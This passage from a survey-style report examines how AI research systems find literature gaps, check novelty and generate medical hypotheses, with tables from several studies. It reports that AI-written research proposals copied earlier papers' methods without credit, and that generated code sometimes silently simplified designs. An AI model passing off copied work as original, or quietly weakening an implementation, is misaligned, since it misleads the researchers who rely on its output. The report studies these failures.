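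3. Re-rank. GPT-4o sorts these by how well they match the idea's application, purpose, mechanism and evaluation. Papers that match on all four come first, and the top ten go on to the last step.
4. Compare. A model reads the idea, the titles and abstracts of the ten papers, and 15 examples that experts have labeled. It then answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives its reasons.

The re-ranking step is there because embeddings are a rough guide to whether two ideas are the same. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Scientific Novelty Detection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reworded idea scored as less similar to the original than some unrelated ideas did.

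The checker counts an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, mechanism or evaluation. A new combination of these, or a new field of application, also counts. This definition is generous enough that another trial of fish oil for Raynaud's would qualify if it measured blood flow in a new way.

On 32 test ideas, mostly about AI research, the checker agreed with the experts 81% of the time, compared with 68% for a plain prompt with no examples. Shahid and colleagues also tested the novelty prompts from two systems that generate research ideas, giving each the same ten papers. The prompt from AI Researcher, by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, reached 78%. The one from The AI Scientist reached 47% and gave no conclusion on 18 of the 32 ideas.

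The difference between 81% and 78% amounts to one idea. The paper's first two authors labeled both the test ideas and the examples in the prompt, so the checker may have learned their personal preferences as well as their definition. The two agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.68.

The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They used 58 ideas that were already in the literature, so "not novel" was always the right answer.

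| Version | Ideas correctly called "not novel" |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 90% |
| Re-ranking by general relevance instead of the four aspects | 14% |
| Embedding filter without re-ranking | 10% |
| Passage search alone | 9% |
| Keyword search alone | 5% |

Shahid and colleagues credit the re-ranker with getting the key papers into the top ten. The top tens of the first two versions shared about eight papers on average, so if Shahid and colleagues are right, the verdict on most ideas depended on about two papers. But the experiment included no novel ideas, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

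### Copied ideas that pass the check

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents, all about AI research. Thirty-six were new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of AI Researcher, and 14 were examples that the makers of AI Researcher and The AI Scientist had published to demonstrate their systems.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy, with each part of the method matching a part of one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors to check every score of 4 or 5.

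Those authors confirmed serious copying in 24% of the documents, with 14% scoring 5 and 10% scoring 4. Including the cases where the authors could not be reached, the figure was 36%. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that matched the weighted adjacency matrix in an existing paper, and the rest of its method matched that paper step by step.

An earlier group of experts had reviewed the same proposal without noticing the copying, but they were scoring it for novelty and feasibility, not looking for a source. Looking for a source can also bias a reviewer, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. Gupta and Pruthi did not have human-written proposals examined the same way, so the study does not show whether the AI systems copied more than people do.

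AI Researcher has a built-in check for copying. A model searches Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, picks the ten most similar papers, and compares each one with the proposal. This check removes only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then tested whether models could recognize them.

| What the detector had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
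| The copied paper itself | 89% | 89% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar | 51% | 69% |
| Parametric knowledge only | 1% | 33% |

Both models recognized most copies when they could see the original. They did much worse when they had to search for it, which suggests that the search is the weak step. GPT-4o's advantage without any search probably comes from having written the copies. Two other services, OpenScholar and the plagiarism detector Turnitin, caught none of the 36 copies they were given.

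### How reliable the verdicts are

These models date from 2024, but newer ones still don't check novelty reliably. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, research ideas with the related work and had them score each idea's novelty from 1 to 5. The models were off by about one point on average and avoided the extreme scores.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested novelty judges on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. The test used papers whose originality reviewers had clearly praised or disputed, and added ideas from an older language model as further examples of low novelty. Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One version of the prompt said that conference reviewers had found one idea in the pair novel and the other not. Removing that sentence changed GPT-5.4's choice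 on 56% of the pairs that included an AI-generated idea.

In the same experiments, the Idea Novelty Checker and the checker from a newer version of The AI Scientist both scored lower than a simple prompt to the same model, which cost as little as one thirty-second as much. All three had to decide whether an idea was original enough for a leading conference, which is a stricter and more subjective standard than whether someone has already published it. The Idea Novelty Checker was built for a slightly different question.

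Giving related papers to models that judge novelty helped some and not others, and sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one. One model correctly called an idea novel, but after reading papers that each covered half of it, the model dismissed it as a direct combination of existing ingredients. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis also combined existing findings, so by that standard it would have been dismissed too.

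In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They rewrote 95 recent AI papers as new-looking proposals, with four levels of disguise, and gave each check a small pool of papers that included the original. They then removed the original, so that the proposal was new relative to the remaining papers. They also tested 400 AI-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier literature but that later papers at least partly carried out. The table covers four of the checks. CoI-Agent is another system that generates research ideas, and ClaimNov is the researchers' own check.

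| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Still rejected without the original (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Researcher | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

AI Researcher's check caught every copy, but it did so by rejecting almost everything. In its original pipeline, the same method removed only about 1% of proposals. The difference may come from the newer model that Liu, Zhao and colleagues used as the judge, or from their pools, which contained only closely related papers. A checker's rejection rate is hard to interpret unless we know which papers it compared the ideas with. The experiment also didn't test the search for similar work, because the original was always among the 20 or so papers in the pool.

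ClaimNov divides a proposal into one to four claims and finds the closest claims in other papers. It rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely covered), and a stronger model then judges whether the whole proposal is new. When researchers added one borrowed part to each of 100 novel ideas, ClaimNov accepted 91 of them and CoI-Agent accepted 76. A novelty check for medical hypotheses needs to tolerate borrowed parts, because the premises ought to be in the literature already.

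### Why a failed search looks like a gap

An invented example shows how missed papers lead to false gaps. A system lists 100 candidate gaps. Forty are open, and one earlier paper has already filled each of the other 60. The system's search finds 70% of those papers, so it drops 42 candidates and reports the remaining 58 as gaps. Of these, 18 (31%) are false, and the system cannot tell from its search results which ones they are.

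If F is the number of filled gaps, U the number of open ones, and r the chance of finding the paper that fills a gap, then

false share = F × (1 − r) / (F × (1 − r) + U)

| Chance of finding the paper | Filled gaps that pass | Gaps reported | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 43 | 7% |
| 70% | 18 | 58 | 31% |
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 43% |
| 20% | 48 | 88 | 55% |

The number of papers that fill each gap also matters. If three papers had filled each gap, and the system had an independent 70% chance of finding each paper, it would miss all three only 2.7% of the time, so it would mistake fewer than two of the 60 filled gaps for open ones. False gaps are therefore most likely on little-studied questions, where a single paper may hold the answer. A system looking for gaps will also find the most candidates among these questions.

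The 70% is close to the 69% GPT-4o reached with a search in Gupta and Pruthi's test, but a search of PubMed can do much worse. Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, gave two small Gemini models biomedical claims to check. For 64 of the claims, experts had already identified a paper that supported or contradicted the claim. Searching with the claim as the query found such a paper for 4 of the 64, or 6%. When the models wrote their own queries, one found such a paper for 19% and the other for 20%. They could search up to four times per claim but often stopped after one.

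These figures understate how useful the searches were, because another paper could have settled the same claim. That isn't possible when only one paper has answered a question. When given the right abstracts, the two models judged 79% and 86% of the full set of 100 claims correctly, compared with 62% each when they searched for themselves.

Few teams have measured how often their novelty searches find the right paper. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes another novelty checker, attributes this to the lack of a reliable answer key. Its team plans to build one from peer reviews in which a reviewer named an earlier paper that undercut a claim to novelty.

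### Using the same search twice

Many systems use the same search engine to propose an idea and to check it. AI Researcher collects papers from Semantic Scholar before it writes its ideas, then searches there again for papers that already contain them. Neither search can find a paper in a regional journal that the index lacks, and if the model describes a condition in only one way, both can miss papers that describe it differently.

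In the invented example, repeating the same search would remove none of the 18 false gaps. A second search that also finds 70% of the papers, but misses different ones, would remove about 13 and leave about 5, reducing the false share from 31% to 12%.

The novelty check can also be limited by what the model learned in training. *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a system for psychiatric research with brain scans, has a model write queries over several rounds until it decides whether an idea is novel. According to the prompt, a query works best if the model can recall the paper's exact title or authors, and the sample query is the title of a famous machine learning paper. Such queries will find papers the model remembers, but a false gap is more likely to come from a forgotten study in a small journal.

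The novelty agent for biology in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) relies less on memory. It splits a hypothesis into the intervention, target, measured outcome and organism, and lists synonyms for each before searching. It then runs a second search, by meaning, to find papers with unusual terminology. For the fish oil hypothesis, the list could include "thicker blood" as well as "blood viscosity".

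Another option is to have the agent assume that a claim is already known and look for the paper that proves it, as in *pAI/MSc* (2026), a system for machine learning theory. If the agent finds one, the system must change the claim or show why the earlier result does not cover it. An agent that starts from this assumption may be more likely to try a second or third query, but it still can't find papers that are not in the index.

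Even with the same papers, the result of a novelty check depends on its settings. *A Two-Level Clinical Novelty Prioritization Framework for Disease Trajectories* (2026) looks for unusual sequences of illness in patients' records. Its estimates of novelty depend on how it puts a sequence into words, which embedding model it uses, and how many neighboring papers it counts.

### Pairs that are missing for a reason

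Some of the 40 open gaps in the example may look open only because failed trials went unpublished. For others, researchers may have had good reason not to try the drug, for example because it cannot reach the affected tissue. If 10 of the 40 had failed in unpublished studies and another 20 were implausible, only 10 of the 58 reported gaps would be worth testing.

Some systems treat the absence of papers as evidence that an idea is new. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) uses a model to judge whether anyone has applied a method to a given biomedical problem, and the prompt lists finding no such papers as one reason to call the application new. *HypoKG* (2026) searches PubMed for papers that mention both ends of a proposed link, and labels 94.5% of its links novel. Such labels reflect what is in the index and don't explain why papers are missing.

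People who work on a question can sometimes explain why a study has not been done. In the pilot by Salem and colleagues, the authors who reviewed GPT-4o's suggestions judged 35% of its proposed research directions invalid, mainly because of feasibility problems such as the limits of current technology or budget. Papers seldom explain why their authors did not run a study, so a literature search is unlikely to find these reasons.

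## How the Medical AI Scientist turns papers into research ideas

The Medical AI Scientist combines the steps covered so far in one pipeline. It finds papers, looks for a gap, proposes an idea, tests it and writes a manuscript about the result. Wu, Zheng and colleagues presented it in March 2026 in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*. Its ideas are all method designs, such as a program for grading photographs of the eye, so its results provide little evidence about hypotheses like Swanson's.

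### Three modes

The modes differ in how much the user supplies. In Reproduction mode, the user specifies a published method, and the system rebuilds it unless a check finds the request harmful. In Innovation mode, the user supplies a task, a dataset and a fixed set of reference papers, and the system must find a gap in those papers and propose something new. In Exploration mode, the user supplies only the task and the dataset, and the system finds its own papers.

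Six modules turn these inputs into a research plan. Only Exploration mode uses the first two.

| Module | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer | The task and the dataset | A structured description of the disease, the data, the way to measure results and the clinical need |
| Explorer | The Analyzer's description | A recent computing method that suits the problem, with its code |
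| Preparer | The papers, supplied or found | Papers and related code in a common format |
| Surveyor | The Preparer's papers and code | Each method broken into general parts, matched to equations and code |
| Generator | The Surveyor's parts and the clinical problem | A design with supporting papers |
| Assessor | The design | A detailed research plan, or the design sent back for revision |

### Finding a problem and a method

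The Analyzer searches medical and technical papers through OpenAlex, an open index of research, and picks a medical paper as the baseline. The Explorer then looks for a newer computing method that could outperform the baseline. It considers how new the method is, how well it performed, how mature its code is, and whether its built-in assumptions fit the clinical problem.

In one worked example, the task was to restore sharp, steady video from poor endoscopy recordings. The system identified flicker between frames as the unsolved problem. It chose a recent method that treats video as continuous in time and adapted it to endoscopy.

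As in Swanson's approach, one group of papers describes a problem and another describes something that might solve it. But the Explorer gives priority to methods with published results and working code, which rules out anything nobody has built yet. Its ideas will therefore tend to apply an existing method to a new medical task. Such ideas can be valuable, and they count as novel under the Idea Novelty Checker's definition.

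### Removing the field's own words

The Surveyor first uses a language model to summarize each paper's main contribution and the outline of its method, leaving out field-specific terms. Wu and colleagues do this to reduce "surface bias", the influence of a paper's wording rather than its method.

Suppose a paper describes a program that examines the whole retina, then the suspected hemorrhages, and combines the two results. Without the medical terms, this becomes a program that combines a summary of an image with summaries of its most informative regions. The same method could apply to skin photographs or mammograms, and two papers from different specialties that use it will look alike. But the outline no longer includes why hemorrhages matter or that they may be only a few pixels wide, so the Generator has to add that knowledge back.

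Next, several agents match each part of the method to its standard mathematical form and to code from public repositories. This step follows *AI-Researcher* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which is a different system from the AI Researcher by Si, Yang and Hashimoto. Tang and colleagues also hide the names of methods and datasets, but in their test tasks, so that a model cannot simply repeat a paper it remembers. Hiding terms before generating an idea might reduce anchoring, since the model has less of the original wording to copy, but Wu and colleagues did not compare ideas produced with and without hidden terms.

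### The clinician and the engineer

The Generator produces the design through what Wu and colleagues call clinician-engineer co-reasoning, though no doctor takes part. Language model agents supply the clinical considerations and also search for and adapt technical methods. The exchange continues until the agents judge the design clinically valid, technically sound and feasible to build. They run on general-purpose models such as GPT-5, so their clinical knowledge is limited to what the model learned in training and what the searches return. If the same model plays both roles, each may miss the other's errors.

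The project's website, CUHK AIM Group's *Medical AI Scientist*, shows an idea before and after this process. The task came from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and involved finding the short phrase in a text that answers a question. The system's first idea was to train a model to pick out a phrase and check that the text supports it, but the idea was vague about how to handle synonyms. The system then drew on four papers:

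- Two papers on biomedical question answering supported going beyond picking a single phrase and adding information about vocabulary and grammar.
- A paper on segmental models supported scoring a whole phrase at once instead of choosing its first and last words separately.
- A machine translation paper supported using optimal transport, a mathematical way of pairing items at the lowest total cost, to match words in the question with words in the text.

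The final design combines the whole-phrase scoring, the word matching, and a small component that handles spelling variants and synonyms. It is more specific than the first idea and easier to build.

Here the system already had a design when it looked for this evidence, and it used the four papers to support and repair that design. Swanson, by contrast, got the idea of fish oil from the papers he read. A search that starts from an idea may be more likely to find support than objections, as Xiao and Yu found when they gave agents a wrong hypothesis. The website also labels the two papers on question answering as medical evidence, although they are about software that processes biomedical text, not about patients.

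Human raters gave the final design 23 points, compared with 14 for the better of two baseline ideas from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The website gives no separate score for the first idea, so the scores don't show how much the four papers added.

The Assessor then checks whether the design is consistent, supported by evidence and feasible. It returns weak designs for revision and rejects unethical ones. Its listed criteria do not include searching for an earlier paper with the same design, so a copied idea could pass if it were well supported and easy to build.

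### From three papers to a retinopathy design

In the main worked example, the system ran in Innovation mode with APTOS 2019, a dataset that sorts retina photographs into five grades of severity for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). It also received three papers on classifying images with diffusion models.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise in small steps, and most such models generate images. One of the three papers, *DiffMIC* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2023), used the technique to classify medical images instead. DiffMIC makes two rough estimates of the grade, a global one from the whole photograph and a local one from six small patches. It averages the two, adds noise, and removes the noise in 60 steps to reach a final answer. Its training uses a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. DiffMIC graded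 85.8% of the APTOS test photographs correctly, while the best earlier method in the comparison graded 83.7% correctly.

The Medical AI Scientist's design keeps the diffusion model, the split into global and local information, and an MMD penalty, which now compares the global features with the local ones. Its main addition is a *class center* for each grade, a running average of the lists of numbers that represent photographs of that grade. After each batch of photographs, the center moves a little:

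new center = β × old center + (1 − β) × average of the new photographs

For example, if β is 0.9, the old center is (2, 0) and the new photographs average (4, 2), the center moves to (2.2, 0.2). One penalty pulls each photograph toward the center of its own grade. Another pushes two centers apart whenever they are closer than a set margin. If the margin is 3, centers 2 apart incur a penalty of 1 (before weighting), and centers 4 apart incur none.

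The aim is to make neighboring grades easier to tell apart. But retinopathy grades are ordered, and the formula sets the same margin between the mildest and most severe grades as between two neighboring grades. One might expect a design built on clinical knowledge to use that order.

The system cited four papers for this design. Two are about cell damage and blood vessel growth in diabetic retinopathy, and they support the statements about the disease. The other two, the 2020 paper on the diffusion method that DiffMIC builds on and a 2012 paper on the statistics behind MMD, support the parts that DiffMIC already had. Judging by their titles, none of the four is about whether class centers improve grading.

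In the appendix, the same task leads to a different design, NVD-DiffNet. One pathway, meant to detect diffuse nerve damage, summarizes a 128×128-pixel version of the photograph as a list of numbers. The other runs a diffusion model on a 512×512-pixel version to find damaged blood vessels, and the summary from the first pathway guides every stage of the diffusion model. A training penalty called focal loss gives more weight to photographs that are hard for the model to classify, which often show the rare, severe stage of the disease.

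NVD-DiffNet cites five papers, one of which links diabetes to nerve damage in the retina. The other four, judging by their titles, show that diffusion models have many uses in medical imaging, including brain scans, microscopy, heart scans and ovarian ultrasound. The design also assumes that diffuse nerve damage is visible in a photograph reduced to 128 pixels, which nobody has checked. In the terms Salem and colleagues use for gaps, this assumption is the warrant that connects the design's grounds to its claim.

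Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same task, dataset and papers. The table shows the main parts that each description lists.

| Part | DiffMIC | Medical AI Scientist, main example | NVD-DiffNet | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Global and local information | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MMD penalty | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
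| Class centers | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adjustment for rare grades | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four new designs keep the basic structure of DiffMIC. Anchoring to the supplied papers would produce this result, but the models might have proposed diffusion anyway, and nobody tested them without the papers here. NVD-DiffNet also closely resembles GPT-5's design, since both use a global summary to guide a local diffusion model. Much of NVD-DiffNet may therefore have come from the supplied papers and the underlying model rather than from the exchange between clinician and engineer.

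### Med-AI Bench and the scores

To test the system, Wu and colleagues built Med-AI Bench from 57 published papers. It covers 19 tasks across six kinds of data: images, video, health records, text, physiological signals such as heart tracings, and combinations of these. Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard paper, and each paper provides one case for each of the three modes, for 171 cases in total. The team favored highly cited papers, so the benchmark leans toward problems that many researchers already work on.

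The idea scores cover only the Innovation and Exploration modes, because Reproduction mode does not require a new idea. That leaves at most 114 of the 171 cases. Language models acting as judges rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on six criteria.

| Criterion | Innovation mode | Exploration mode | Highest baseline score in either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.07 | 4.07 | 3.42 |
| Maturity (complete and easy to build) | 4.61 | 4.74 | 3.58 |
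| Generalizability | 3.44 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Interpretability | 3.83 | 3.81 | 3.42 |
| Utility | 3.56 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| Ethicality | 3.39 | 3.64 | 3.05 |

The system led on every criterion, with its largest lead on maturity and its smallest on utility, which measures potential for clinical use. For novelty, the two baselines scored 3.00 and 3.12 in Innovation mode and 3.42 and 3.05 in Exploration mode.

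Three human experts, who did not know which system had written each idea, also preferred the Medical AI Scientist. They scored its ideas 4.40 for novelty and 4.65 for maturity in Innovation mode, and 4.32 and 4.68 in Exploration mode. Its lead on utility and interpretability was smaller.

The experts scored the system's ideas similarly. The average of 4.40 had a standard deviation of 0.49. If the experts gave whole numbers, that is the smallest spread possible for this average, so every rating was a 4 or a 5. The same is true of the other three scores. These ratings separate the system from its baselines but give little help in choosing its best idea.

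The raters were not searching for earlier papers with the same ideas, so they could have missed copying, as reviewers did in Gupta and Pruthi's study. The amount of detail in the ideas may also have influenced their ratings. Wu and colleagues point to the system's "richer and more explicit set of equations" as a sign of a more concrete design, but a design can have many equations and still be close to existing work.

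### What the comparison leaves open

In Innovation mode, the baselines received the same reference papers as the Medical AI Scientist, so the comparison is fair and access to those papers cannot explain the difference in scores. The difference could come from the extra searches, the Surveyor's rewriting, the exchange between agents, the repeated revision, or the larger amount of computing.

In Exploration mode, the system searched for papers, while the baselines started from only the task and the dataset. Retrieval may explain part of the system's lead in this mode, but so may the other differences between the systems. The system scored 4.07 for novelty both in this mode and when it worked from a fixed reading list, which might suggest that a fixed list does not limit it. Because it used papers in both modes, the scores can't be used to tell what it would propose without any.

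Separating these effects requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures the change. The obvious test is to run the same pipeline with its literature searches turned off. The appendix contains the retinopathy and endoscopy cases but no ablation of the idea pipeline. Other teams have tested retrieval in isolation, but with different systems.

*Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, and the evidence for it has the same gap. The system designs software for medical image segmentation, which means outlining organs or diseased tissue in a scan. It reads recent abstracts, extracts unsolved problems, and searches the literature separately on each theme before it writes proposals. Gao and colleagues tested it on 31 datasets published in 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training.

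The researchers ran Camyla twice, changing only the model that wrote the proposals. It beat the strongest of 14 existing designs on 22 datasets with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and on 18 with DeepSeek V3.2. In half of the 22 wins, Camyla nearly tied with the existing design on overlap with the experts' outlines and won on boundary accuracy. It made an average of 17 attempts per dataset in one run and 28 in the other, so the wins reflect repeated trial and error as well as good proposals.

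Removing Camyla's method for choosing which proposal to pursue, its memory of earlier trials, or its varied feedback after failures made the results worse. None of the ablations removed the literature search. Gao and colleagues state that asking a model directly for ideas tends to produce generic ones. This is plausible, but the ablations did not test it.

### Citations and hallucination

Wu and colleagues write that the clinician-engineer exchange reduces hallucination. Their main evidence is that the system's designs come with papers that a reader can look up, while they mark the designs from GPT-5 and Gemini as having no traceable evidence.

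Traceable citations let a reader check a statement, but, as in the retinopathy designs, a citation can support one statement while the important one next to it has no support. Measuring hallucination would require checking each claim in every proposal against its source and comparing the share of unsupported claims with the baselines' share. Wu and colleagues do not report these shares.

The closest measure is the interpretability score, which includes traceability. The LLM judges gave the system 3.83 and 3.81, compared with at most 3.42 for the baselines. The score reflects a judge's overall impression of the reasoning and doesn't measure whether each statement is true.

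### From design to working code

The system was better than the baselines at producing code that runs. The table shows the share of experiments that finished.

| Mode | Medical AI Scientist | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | 91% | 72% | 40% |
| Innovation | 93% | 60% | 49% |
| Exploration | 86% | 75% | 53% |

An experiment counted as a success if training finished without numerical failure, the error fell, and the program saved a working model. A design could meet these conditions and still grade photographs worse than existing software. To save time, the researchers ran the experiments on random samples of the datasets.

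Wu and colleagues then had ten specialists in medical AI rate 20 papers on retinopathy grading without knowing who had written them. The system wrote five, and the other 15 were human-written papers from three established conferences. The system's papers scored about as well as the human ones overall but lower on the range of experiments (3.44 against 3.68). An AI reviewer gave the system's papers an average of 4.60 out of 10, compared with 4.86 for the papers from MICCAI, the leading conference of the three, and 4.06 and 3.74 for those from the other two. A 2025 conference on AI scientists, which took 36.8% of its 114 submissions, accepted one of the system's manuscripts.

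These ratings compare manuscripts on one well-studied task, so they are weaker evidence about the other 18. The survey *AutoResearch AI* places medical research systems at a level where AI does much of the work but people must check the results, and describes the Medical AI Scientist as a supervised research loop.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some designs are too intricate. When a design is hard to build, the code may silently simplify or weaken parts of it. The experiment then tests something other than the hypothesis, so a poor result does not show that the idea was wrong.

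In one example from Camyla's records, the task was to outline the optic disc in photographs of the eye. The outlines were graded by Dice score, which ranges from 0 for no overlap with an expert's outline to 1 for an exact match. The existing design scored 0.714. Camyla proposed dividing the image more finely where it contained more detail, but the first version of the code used a fixed grid instead and scored 0.610. A later version that followed the proposal scored 0.799. If Camyla had stopped after the first version, it would have rejected an untested idea. To avoid this, an agent compares the code with the proposal after each disappointing trial.

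The Medical AI Scientist also has an agent that compares the design with the results, but Wu and colleagues still list unfaithful code among the system's weaknesses. They add that its methods do not yet match the best published ones and that their experiments used only predefined datasets. A retinopathy design that does well on APTOS 2019 might therefore do worse on photographs from another hospital's cameras or a different group of patients.

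## Whether retrieved evidence makes hypotheses more accurate

The Medical AI Scientist was not tested with its literature searches turned off. Xiong and colleagues compared models with and without literature searches on a much simpler task, a benchmark called TruthHypo. A model receives the names of two things, such as a chemical and a gene, and predicts how one relates to the other. The correct answers come from papers published later.

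### TruthHypo

The questions come from PubTator 3.0, a knowledge graph that software compiles from biomedical papers. Xiong and colleagues let the models use relations from papers published before 2023 as evidence, and tested them on relations from papers published from 2024 on. They dropped any test pair that the earlier data already connected and kept only relations that more than one paper reported. They also added pairs with no recorded relation, so that a model could not do well by predicting a link every time.

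The test has 2,024 questions: 1,209 about a chemical and a gene, 547 about two genes, and 268 about a disease and a gene. Each question offers three answers. For a chemical and a gene, the choices are that the two rise and fall together, one rises as the other falls, or they have no relation. Always giving the most common answer for each type of pair would score 41%.

Four models from 2024 answered under four conditions. In the first, a model relied only on what it had learned in training. In the second, it also read 32 passages that BM25 retrieved from PubMed papers published before 2023. In the third, it read chains of links between the two entities in the earlier part of the graph, written out as text. In the fourth, it read both the passages and the chains. The table shows the share of correct answers.

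| Model | No help | Papers | Graph | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 44.8% | 43.7% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 52.0% | 54.8% | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.8% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 67.0% |

Papers alone raised or lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Papers and the graph together added 5.1 points for GPT-4o, or about 104 more correct answers. They added 5.9 points for Llama-3.1-70B, which gained even more from the graph alone. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, lost 3.6 points and fell below the 41% it could have scored without reading the questions.

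The papers also changed the kind of mistakes the models made, though the direction varied by model. With papers, GPT-4o predicted fewer links. Its recall, the share of real links it predicted, fell from 70% to 64%, while its precision rose from 88% to 91%. GPT-4o mini predicted more links, so its recall rose from 84% to 92% and its precision fell from 80% to 78%. When GPT-4o had both sources, its recall reached 89% with almost no loss of precision, so most of its gain came from recognizing more of the real links.

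The test may make the retrieved papers look less useful than they are. The models' training data could include papers from 2023, but the PubMed passages could not. Neither part of the graph includes papers from 2023, so the test may include relations that a 2023 paper reported first and that the models already knew. Any score could also be too low, because "no relation" means only that the graph records none, and a model could lose a point for predicting a link that researchers have yet to find.

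TruthHypo's task is also easier than proposing a hypothesis, because the question includes both ends of the link. The equivalent for Raynaud's would be to ask what fish oil does to the disease, which leaves out Swanson's harder step of thinking of fish oil.

### Why extra text can hurt

The 32 passages added about 12,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question that otherwise took about 150. They probably don't contain the answer, because Xiong and colleagues removed the pairs that earlier papers had already linked. At best, the passages supply premises from which the model can work out the answer, but they may also be irrelevant.

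Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, measured how often searches return irrelevant passages. They used 200 medical questions with known answers, so the results show how models handle retrieved text, not how well they form hypotheses. Eighteen medical experts judged only 21.8% of the top 16 passages relevant, and for 31% of the questions they found no relevant passages. GPT-4o's score for factual answers fell from 68% without the passages to 62% with them.

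The same study suggests that retrieved text can lead a model to omit facts it would otherwise include. The experts listed the facts that a good answer must contain. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, Llama-3.1-8B included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it had no passages. When the search found the evidence and the model cited it, the model included the fact more often than it did without passages.

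A model may also treat the lack of a direct statement as evidence against a link. Among the hypotheses that their checking method rated as well supported, Xiong and colleagues found a common error in which the model concluded that two entities had no association although the evidence pointed to one. GPT-4o's lower recall when given papers fits this pattern, since the model could easily mistake 32 passages that never connect a chemical to a gene for a negative result.

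In the other type, the model only repeated or paraphrased the text it had read. Suppose the question is whether a drug affects a certain gene, and the abstracts report that the drug reduces inflammation and that the gene is active in inflamed tissue. Such a model might answer that "the drug reduces inflammation, a process in which the gene is active". Each part of the answer has a source, but the model has not predicted whether the drug affects the gene.

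Better searching reduces some of these problems. Kim and colleagues rewrote the search queries and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. On 2,374 further questions, this version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models they tested. Its advantage over using no retrieval shrank as the models improved, and the two strongest models gained nothing.

### The KnowHD detector

To find unsupported statements, Xiong and colleagues built a hallucination detector called KnowHD. It checks the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, in three steps:

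1. A language model splits the hypothesis and the reasoning behind it into separate claims.
2. For each claim, the system retrieves up to eight PubMed passages with BM25, the relations in the graph that join entities named in the claim, or both.
3. A language model judges whether this evidence fully supports the claim.

The groundedness score is the share of claims that pass:

groundedness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

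Here n is the number of claims, and each claim's s is 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model in 1986 had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's with the following reasoning, which includes one invented claim.

| Claim | Supported by earlier papers? | s |
|---|---|---|
| Some patients with Raynaud's have unusually viscous blood | Yes | 1 |
| Their red blood cells are less flexible | Yes | 1 |
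| Fish oil in the diet lowers blood viscosity | Yes | 1 |
| Fish oil raises the temperature of the whole body | No (invented) | 0 |
| Fish oil will reduce attacks of Raynaud's | No (new) | 0 |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. The detector correctly gives the invented claim a 0, but it also gives a 0 to the new conclusion, which is the hypothesis itself.

A higher groundedness score does not always mean a more accurate answer. When GPT-4o mini received papers, its groundedness rose and its accuracy fell for all three types of pair.

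| Type of pair | Groundedness, no help | Groundedness, papers | Accuracy, no help | Accuracy, papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 74.5% | 83.2% | 61.3% | 59.8% |
| Disease and gene | 78.9% | 85.3% | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| Two genes | 76.2% | 84.5% | 53.0% | 51.2% |

One reason is probably that the KnowHD detector searches the same collection with the same method as the system that supplied the papers. A model that repeats what it has just read will make claims that KnowHD can easily confirm.

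The groundedness score was more informative among answers produced under the same condition. GPT-4o mini with both sources got 61.0% of the chemical and gene questions right, but 72.8% of those where its groundedness was above 80%. Part of this difference may come from the questions, because a well-studied gene has more evidence for the model to reason from and for the detector to find.

Another groundedness measure has a similar weakness, because it reflects how closely a text follows its sources, whether or not the sources make a coherent argument. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on chains of medical papers in which each paper builds on the one before. They scored how faithfully its reasoning and hypotheses followed the chain it received. On 30 sound chains, the trained model scored 0.327 and the untrained one 0.305, a small difference given how widely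 the scores varied. The trained model scored higher, 0.364, on chains in which irrelevant papers had replaced some of the links.

### Choosing the best-grounded hypothesis

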